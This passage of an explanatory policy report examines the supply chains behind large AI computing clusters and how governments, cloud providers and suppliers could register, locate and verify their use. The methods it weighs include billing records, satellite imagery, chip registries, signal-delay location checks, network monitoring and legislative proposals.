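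| Chip manufacture | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced chips | Several years |
| Advanced lithography | ASML, 100% | A decade or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, more than half; Samsung and Micron, the rest | Two to three years for a new plant |
| Large transformers | Many makers, but imports meet about 80% of US demand | Two to four years' wait |

Nvidia sells well over 80% of the AI chips that any company can buy, but its share falls to about 60% if the count includes chips that Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres. Amazon's site at New Carlisle is evidence that a very large cluster can be built without Nvidia's chips. Switching is slow, though, because developers have to adapt software they wrote for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

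A builder that stops buying from Nvidia still depends on Nvidia's suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but neither could replace TSMC's output soon. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but most of its advanced capacity is still in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would disrupt supplies to nearly every cluster builder at once.

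TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial maker of machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML and its partners took about two decades to develop them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but had not yet produced working chips with it, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

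High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Making it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory, so the growth of AI has caused a shortage of both. By late 2025 SK Hynix had sold its whole output for 2026, and Micron had decided to stop selling memory to consumers under its own brand. Both companies planned to open large new plants in 2027. How far the shortage had eased by December 2026 is unconfirmed.

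Grid equipment has more suppliers, but the waits are just as long. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and a new customer who ordered one in 2025 could expect to wait until about 2030. That wait helps explain why xAI brought in trailer-mounted turbines.

US policy could make the wait longer. On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid. His Executive Order 14421 allows the Energy Department to prohibit, license or attach conditions to purchases of such equipment if it has links to a "covered foreign entity" and poses certain security risks (National Law Review, 2026). The order covers transformers, circuit breakers, batteries, backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies, along with their software and remote maintenance.

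The effect of the order, which is not a blanket ban, depends on rules the department has yet to write. The department took comments until 9 October, and whether it has proposed rules since is unconfirmed. The order exempts equipment used only for local distribution, so the department will have to decide whether that covers a substation serving a single data centre. The rules could also affect clusters that are already running, because the department may set conditions on the continued use of installed equipment. The Commerce Department has separate powers over foreign technology in data centres, but according to PYMNTS, it had finalised no rules specific to data centres as of June 2026.

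### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Several suppliers also finance the companies that buy from them. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing that runs on Nvidia's chips. A month earlier AMD promised OpenAI up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, in stages as OpenAI installs AMD's chips.

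Cloud hosts have similar ties to the laboratories they serve. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computing to it. Microsoft does the same with OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A laboratory can reduce each host's power over it by spreading its work across several hosts, as Anthropic has done with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but each host then sees a smaller part of that work.

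The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined these ties in a January 2025 staff report, based on documents it had ordered the companies to hand over. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some control or exclusive terms. The laboratories had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so much of the money went back to the investor.

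The FTC's staff saw three possible harms. The partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing and engineers, they could make it costly for a laboratory to change provider, and they gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Competition authorities have mostly not intervened in the partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control. It had already closed reviews of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In November 2025 the European Commission began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should face the stricter duties of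 the Digital Markets Act, and planned to finish within about a year. The outcome is unconfirmed, as is whether any authority has since made a cloud company give up its stake in a laboratory.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Cloud providers are useful to a regulator because of the same access to customers' information that worried the FTC's staff. Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use them as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Airlines and banks already do this kind of work. An airline checks passengers' identities and may have to deny boarding, and a bank must look for suspicious payments. Under the proposal, a cloud provider would have four roles.

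As a **securer**, the provider protects the model and the customer's data from theft. It already guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and separates one customer's work from another's. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough to stop opportunistic attackers if the customer also takes care, but almost certainly not enough to stop hackers working for a state.

As a **record keeper**, the provider logs who used which machines, when and how much. Officials could use totals to follow trends and ask for details after an accident to find out who was responsible. The provider would normally share the details only when a law or warrant required it.

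As a **verifier**, the provider checks what the customer claims. It might confirm the customer's identity, or compare the declared use with how the machines behave. Before letting a large training run start, it could also ask for proof that the customer had notified the government.

As an **enforcer**, a provider slows, limits or ends a customer's access. Providers can already close an account, but they generally can't block one particular model, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it. Heim and colleagues would keep this role separate from verification. A provider might have to act on information from the police, and a violation it discovers itself might call for a report to the authorities rather than a shutdown.

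### What the invoice reveals

For much of this, a provider needs little more than its billing records. Suppose that a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 60 days. The invoice shows 43.2 million chip-hours, which the customer can hardly falsify because they determine the price. Taking 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, as before:

43.2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is a ceiling, since no job keeps every chip fully busy. If the provider's power readings or the chips' own counters suggest 40% utilisation, the estimate falls:

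1.6 × 10^26 FLOP × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The ceiling is above California's threshold of 10^26 and the estimate is below it, so the provider would have to check utilisation before deciding whether to report the customer. Even then, the figure covers all the customer's work on those chips, which may include more than one model.

In an example from Heim and colleagues, about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. At the speed used here, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time and pass the threshold after 57 days. The difference would matter to an official who relied on the example to set a reporting deadline.

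A customer could also split the work by renting another 30,000 chips from a second provider on the same terms. Its total would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but each provider would see only half. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers also track the rate of computing. Here each provider would see 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to reach the threshold in 97 days, and could flag the customer. Someone would still have to combine the two reports, and the providers would need a common format.

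Telling whether a computing job is training is harder than measuring the job's size. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six commercial providers said that they and others often collect data on power, network traffic and chip activity to improve their services. In one experiment the paper cites, a program trained on records of more than 3,000 AI jobs could tell ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. But Heim and colleagues note that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data centre would have. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

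The signs of training that Heim and colleagues list, such as steady chip activity and little outside network traffic, date from early 2024 and best fit the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning may look much more like serving users. A customer could also disguise its work, though Heim and colleagues expect that this would usually slow the work down.

### Know-your-customer rules that never took effect

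The US government has tried to give cloud providers some of these duties. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities. Biden's 2023 order on AI extended this requirement to resellers abroad and called for reports on large training runs (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

Commerce proposed a rule covering both orders in January 2024. It would have required each US cloud provider and its foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government could also have restricted access for foreigners who used the services for cyberattacks. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposal carried significant civil and criminal penalties. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*,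 based on a March 2025 copy, still listed the rule as not enacted. No final rule has been confirmed since then.

The proposal was too broad and too narrow to serve as oversight of large clusters. It covered every foreign customer, however small. A federal advisory committee on telecommunications had objected that such checks would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and US companies' sales abroad. The proposal also left out American customers and gave providers no explicit duty to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be dangerous. Heim and colleagues would check only customers, foreign or American, that use enough computing for the most advanced models.

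Congress has considered a different approach, which is to extend export controls to cloud services. The House passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie. Freshfields notes that BIS would have to work out the details. The Senate had not passed its version when BIS issued its own rule in November, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first. The BIS rule already requires chip suppliers to look into their customers' customers, but only for foreign data centres and mainly to find Chinese users.

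### Nvidia as a private gatekeeper

Nvidia has gone further than the law required, at least on paper. Over the summer, Nvidia told cloud companies that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China, according to a Financial Times report from early November 2026. The condition applied worldwide, but only to future agreements, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. That year, Nvidia also more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips.

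Nvidia's sales teams reportedly passed on the 51% rule by word of mouth. The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* states that there was no written notice and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the report is accurate, a private company set a worldwide limit on who may use advanced computing, and a cloud provider that disagreed had no written rule to challenge and nobody to appeal to.

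Nvidia's other tool is Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. It can estimate a chip's location from how long signals take to travel between the chip and servers run by Nvidia. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) described the software as optional. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia later required it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips.

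On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that the tool will let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to check sites after delivery, create the post of chief compliance officer and support a law to back the new BIS rule. The compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

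The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about half as many as the first Colossus had in March 2025, and a chip's location does not show what the chip is being used to train. Nvidia's announcement also leaves out neoclouds based in the United States and laboratories that own their clusters there. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty it will impose.

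Nvidia also has limited power over chips it has already sold. In August 2025 it rejected proposals for a remote shutdown function, arguing that hackers could exploit it (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). Nvidia can refuse a customer's next order, but that would not shut down a finished cluster.

### Would a supplier turn away its best customer?

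A supplier that strictly enforces a rule loses sales, and may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic, it would give up $1.25 billion a month. Smugglers also have a strong reason to deceive suppliers. TechRadar reports that in October 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally and about $2.8 million in China, so a smuggler could gain more than $2 million on each rack. The deceived supplier still gets paid for the original sale.

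Nvidia's record on Megaspeed inspires little confidence in it as an overseer. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with this customer and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips. BIS later blacklisted Megaspeed, though nobody has proved in court that it diverted any chips. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee questions Nvidia's public statements about diversion more generally, citing criminal cases involving $510 million of servers and $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

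A supplier acting as overseer can also come under political pressure. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. A company that relies on the president's goodwill for its export licences and its choice of chief executive may find it hard to apply rules that the president dislikes. Nvidia announced the location requirement one week after Huang's return and a day before Congress was due to question him.

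Even an attentive supplier can miss a customer's real purpose. In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC had supplied matching chips to another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped the shipments and informed the US government only after the analysts' discovery. A manufacturer has the full design of every chip it makes, but TSMC could not tell from the design where the chips would end up.

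The best counterargument is that banks also profit from the customers they have to check, and they check them anyway because the law can punish them severely if they don't. This suggests that suppliers could police their customers if a regulator inspected and fined the suppliers. The new BIS rule partly does this for sales abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS maintains that its rules have prohibited renting restricted chips to Chinese companies since 2023, so suppliers may have to worry about past sales too. No US law gives suppliers a comparable duty when a domestic customer trains a dangerous model.

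Such a duty could harm competition. Cloud providers often compete with the laboratories they host, and stricter record keeping would give them more of the information that concerned the FTC's staff. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the measures would apply only to a few very large customers. But hosts have the most to gain from knowing what those customers, such as Anthropic at SpaceX, are training.

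Supplier oversight works least well where a developer owns its cluster. Heim and colleagues would count such a company as its own provider, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. It would have to keep records, but the people checking a training run would answer to the executives who ordered it. Google, for example, designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its models in them. The nearest outside supplier with leverage over its computing is TSMC, which makes the chips but cannot see how Google uses them.

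## How could an outsider verify what a cluster is doing?

An outsider can estimate the size of a large cluster fairly well, but there is no proven way to establish what it computed without relying on the operator. That gap matters most where one company owns the data centre and also trains the models, as Google does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task of verification into four questions:

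- Does the operator have large clusters that it has not declared?
- Have its declared clusters done any large job that it left out?
- Did each declared job take place as described?
- Did the models, data and code in those jobs comply with the rules?

A "large" cluster here means one with thousands of advanced chips. Verification needs good answers to all four questions, because an operator with something to hide needs only one weak spot. Methods that work from outside the site mainly help with the first question. The other three require access to the machines, their records or the people who run them.

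### Satellite images and power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find a site and estimate its size. They start from news, permits and satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans. Because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, the cooling capacity indicates the power of the machines inside:

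power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to a cooling capacity of about 212 MW.

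To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, Epoch AI needs to know the type of chip. If the type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment. It lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as "speculative".

Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another value, they were between 77% and 118% of it. But it had adjusted the model to fit those values, so errors at a new site may be larger. Its broader margin, a factor of 1.4 for most estimates, is safer to use.

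Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. The researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a single building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outside fans, although each can house tens of thousands of chips. The estimates are most reliable where several sources agree. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

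Satellite images are also a good way to check companies' claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that even the foundations were unfinished. Images are cheap, at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and can be obtained without the operator's cooperation. However, they show little once a building is finished, apart from whether cars are parked outside.

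Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% (plausible range 30 to 79%) of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, up from 26% at the end of March. Satellite images therefore can't yet rule out undeclared clusters, especially ones with only a few thousand chips.

An electricity meter adds some information about what a cluster is doing. Ansari describes large training runs as using steady, high power in a distinctive pattern. Meta's Llama 3 paper reported that thousands of chips pausing or resuming together could instantly change a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts. Serving users should look different, because demand rises and falls over the day. But a climate simulation can also use a lot of power for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Frequent readings would also reveal more about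 a company's business than a monthly total does.

### Counting the chips

A registry would give every advanced chip an ID and record who owns it and where it is, from manufacture to disposal. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make such chips in 2023, including those using somewhat older technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the registry global and also tracking critical components.

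The US government has only part of such a record. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export filings show BIS how many chips a company has shipped over time, but not how many are at a site today. Only foreign data centres with a special BIS authorisation must keep an inventory and report on it twice a year. Chips that never leave the United States don't appear in export filings.

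An inspector doesn't have to check every chip against the registry. Suppose that 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The result is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. If only 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would need a sample of about 300. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive and expensive, and would reserve it for exports with a high risk of diversion.

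They also propose a check that needs no visit, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Removing a few chips is routine. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

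Inspections can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included deceiving inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a more basic problem in Iraq, where it concentrated on known facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to consider all the information it had about a country. A chip registry has the same limit, because an inspector can confirm that registered chips are present but not that there are no unregistered ones.

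A registry reveals less than most other methods. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership and location of chips less sensitive than their use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a registry doesn't show what the chips are used for, so a chip that trains models would have the same record as one that answers questions.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

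Between inspections, a chip can provide evidence of its own location. The think tank IAPS proposed this in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, partly as a way to find stolen or missing chips. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, the figure that the internet standards body IETF (2026) uses in a draft on location claims. For a round trip of one millisecond:

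1 ms ÷ 2 = 0.5 ms in each direction

0.5 ms × 200 km per ms = 100 km

The chip is therefore within 100 km of the server, and probably closer, since cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay. The blog post *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* uses the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, for its outer limit. That gives a limit of 150 km, which is safer if part of the route might not be fibre.

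A short delay in a chip's reply to a server proves that the chip is near, but a longer delay is ambiguous, since a 10-millisecond reply could come from 1,000 km away or over a slow connection next door. Using several servers narrows down the location because the chip must be within range of all of them, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Even then, a 100 km circle around a server in Singapore includes the data centres across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, so this check alone could not establish which country a chip is in.

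*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a chip rented from a cloud provider. Measured delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of eleven false ones. Nvidia's location tool applies the same principle on a much larger scale, but Nvidia runs the servers, so a regulator who uses the results has to trust Nvidia instead of the operator.

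Cost is a minor obstacle, since the chip software and servers would cost a tiny fraction of what a single large cluster does. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari, citing the same IAPS study, gives less than $1 million over several years.

The check depends on knowing which chip replied. An attacker with physical access might be able to extract a chip's secret key, so Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. On 24 Nvidia H200s, they ran a program that makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, finishing in an order that varies from chip to chip. One run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and if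 that time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance estimate could be wrong by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature.

Locating a chip reveals little that its operator would want to keep secret. The check works only after the chip is installed and connected, and the result is the same whether the chip is training a model or serving users.

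### Evidence about the work

**Operator logs** are the easiest evidence to collect of what a cluster does. Ordinary training appears as one job that keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while serving users appears as many separate requests on smaller groups of chips. Reinforcement learning combines both patterns.

Ansari considers software that classifies jobs automatically ready for use where the operator cooperates, and cites the same experiment as Heim and colleagues. But the program in that experiment distinguished between model designs, which is weak evidence that software can tell training from inference, and even weaker evidence that it can tell reinforcement learning from either. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such programs on operators who want to hide something. The operator also owns the logs, which can reveal its customers and plans.

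**Signed records** would make falsification harder. With "secure boot", a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could record what the chip runs and sign the record with a key built in at the factory. An outsider could then confirm which chip produced the record and that nobody has changed it. If the record identifies the program, the outsider can also tell training from inference directly, because only training changes the model's parameters. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to withstand a dishonest owner.

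A related feature, Confidential Computing, could keep the model secret during a check. The developer and the inspector each supply encrypted data, which the hardware unlocks only for a program that both have approved. The program outputs a result as brief as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology, for safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Ansari, using sources that are a few years old, reports that the feature did not yet work across several AI chips at once. It is unconfirmed whether the feature now works across a whole training cluster.

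Chipmakers could also add a tamper-resistant meter that counts operations. One design would put 10,000 small security blocks of 40,000 transistors each on a chip, for a total of 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the feature. If work began now, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

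**Network monitoring** works with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in Oxford in April 2026, describes a device that uses passive splitters to copy the light signals on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The auditor stores only a "hash" of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data itself. The auditor can later require the operator to submit the original data for some of the traffic to a secure facility. If the submitted data doesn't match the hash, the operator has changed the data.

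This would give an auditor a reliable sample of what entered and left the cluster. The sample would include answers sent to users but miss most of a training run's traffic, which stays inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring that traffic with taps on the links between chips. The taps could expose a developer's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to examine the devices first. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not address undeclared clusters or which jobs a law should allow.

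**Partial re-running** tests whether a declared training job happened. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters, records which data came next and gives the inspector a hash of each saved copy. The inspector later picks a few segments of the training at random, reruns each one from the saved parameters with the recorded data, and checks whether the result closely matches the next saved copy.

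Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 segments. If 5% of them were false, a random check of 60 would again find at least one with a probability of 95%. On a separate, trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, this would take:

60 × 10^22 FLOP = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^17 FLOP/s) = 1.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 17 days

Checking a training run by re-running parts of it on a trusted cluster would use 0.6% of the original computing. The check would require the model, the code and the training data, so both sides must be able to secure the trusted cluster. Inspectors could re-run samples of inference in a similar way, although small numerical differences between runs complicate the comparison. Reliable protocols for re-running training are still a research problem.

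Re-running declared jobs can't show that no other jobs ran. To check that, an inspector has to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the cluster could have done. In 30 days at full speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. At the 38 to 43% utilisation that Meta measured, they would perform between 9.8 × 10^25 and 1.11 × 10^26. The difference between those two totals, 1.3 × 10^25, is more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. An inspector would therefore need a much more precise utilisation figure to be sure that no such model was missing from the declarations.

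### Inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers

Employees know things about a cluster that instruments can't detect. An engineer who schedules jobs knows whether a cluster is training a model or serving users, and usually why. Large runs also involve many people, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists hundreds of contributors. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to start soon, and would limit them to confidential reports on defined subjects. How well these programmes work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are to the company.

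Interviews can reveal contradictions between employees' accounts, but some people lie well. Intelligence agencies can investigate without anyone's consent, although other governments can do little to check the agencies' reports. Baker and colleagues doubt that any of these methods would reliably catch the small-scale use of an advanced model, because that takes very few people.

Resident evaluators, such as METR's researchers at Anthropic, can compare what employees say with internal records. They also learn far more than a pass-or-fail result, so companies restrict what they may see and publish. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use, but cites an assessment by Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding form is not yet feasible. That form would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware, and continuous monitoring for deception.

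### How ready the methods are

In the April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have at least a working prototype, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to a working prototype. The table gives the ratings most relevant to verification.

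| Method | Ansari's rating | Known use or test |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Everyday use by cloud providers |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Ordinary metering of whole sites |
| Classifying jobs | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term against evasion | Experiments on recorded jobs |
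| Chip registry | Near-term | No complete registry confirmed |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance | Nvidia's tool, on more than 100,000 chips |
| Signed records | Near-term with commercial features; requires R&D to withstand determined attackers | Cloud security |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Re-running training | Requires R&D | No test on a leading developer's cluster confirmed |
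| Joint approval before a training run | Speculative | No prototype |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Export-control checks |

Such ratings age quickly and involve considerable judgement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that location checks based on signal delay would take two to four years, but Nvidia had its location-checking tool on many chips within 18 months. For Ansari's September 2026 paper on inference, which uses the same scale, a second person re-rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, matching the original rating on five and differing by one step on the other two.

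Baker and colleagues group the methods for looking inside a cluster into six layers: chip security features, network taps, sensors combined with re-running, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Each complete layer could in principle answer all four questions alone, but several together would be much stronger. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance of at least one detecting it would be 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. In practice the layers may share weaknesses, since the same company might design the chips and supply the monitoring software.

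Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. How much that matters depends on the operator. Ansari argues that hardware checks don't have to be unbreakable. They only need to make cheating cost more than compliance for a company trying to avoid a rule, while an attack on the chips by a government with specialised laboratories should at least leave traces that inspectors can find. The standard for governments would matter for a treaty.

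## What could public oversight of these clusters look like?

Technical checks are of little use unless someone has the legal power to demand them and act on the results. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed at least ten ways to create that power. The American bills mostly regulate developers and their models, so few would let officials find out where the large clusters are.

| Design | Covers | Disclosure | Inspector | Power to stop | Needed to enact |
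|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential cluster register | Owners and tenants of large clusters | Location, capacity, operator, users | Officials, if Congress allows visits | None | Presidential order for one survey; a statute for a lasting register |
| Licensing of training runs | Developers above a threshold | Risk assessment and security plans | Regulator or outside assessors | Regulator | A statute |
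| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Safety framework, incidents, audits | Private auditors and verifiers | Commerce Secretary | A statute |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators of costly, high-earning systems | Serious incidents | None confirmed | Homeland Security | A statute |
| Secure AI Act | Providers of models with dangerous abilities | The model itself, plus a public register entry | National Security Agency | None | A statute |
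| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers above 10^25 operations | Left largely to a new department | New department | The act itself, then the department | A statute |
| Industry body like FINRA | Member companies | Set by the body | The body's examiners | The body, over its members | Agreement; a statute to make membership compulsory |
| Public computing | Users of a public cluster | Set by the public operator | Public operator | Public operator | Money |
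| Agency like the IAEA | Member states and their developers | National reports on runs and data centres | International inspectors | National regulators | A treaty |
| MIRI draft agreement | Clusters above 16 H100s | Location and use of chips | International inspectors | Member states | A treaty led by the US and China |

Bills that lapse in January would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed. With those seats, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override a presidential veto. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Trump's Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before release. A licensing law therefore has little chance before his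 term ends in January 2029 unless many Republicans support it.

### Registering clusters and licensing training runs

The most modest design is a confidential register. Congress could revive the reporting duty that Trump revoked in 2025 and add what the 2024 draft left out, especially each site's location, its large tenants and any links to other sites. SpaceX's tenants can leave on 90 days' notice, so owners would have to report a change of tenant when it happens rather than quarterly. A register would not let officials stop a training run, but it would let those with access quickly find out whose chips were at a site and whom to call.

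Belfield describes how notification could grow into licensing. Developers would first tell the government about planned training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a "safety case" (a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe). Nuclear plant operators already prepare safety cases. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as happens with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

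In 2024 Belfield expected such rules to concern five to ten companies, each able to do a frontier run once or twice a year, which would mean 5 to 20 applications annually. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the number could now be far higher, because Colossus 2 could in theory do more than 120 runs above that threshold a year. A regulator would need to set a higher threshold or license developers instead of individual runs.

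Belfield's main sanction is to deny chips to companies that refuse oversight. US officials can do this to buyers abroad, but they would need a new law to do it at home. Belfield also proposes that the largest data centres send auditors anonymised usage reports. In one version, taken from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not solve its puzzle in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, which protects the customer's secrets. But a chip may also be busy answering users' questions, so the method works best for chips that the operator has declared idle.

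### The FRONTIER Act

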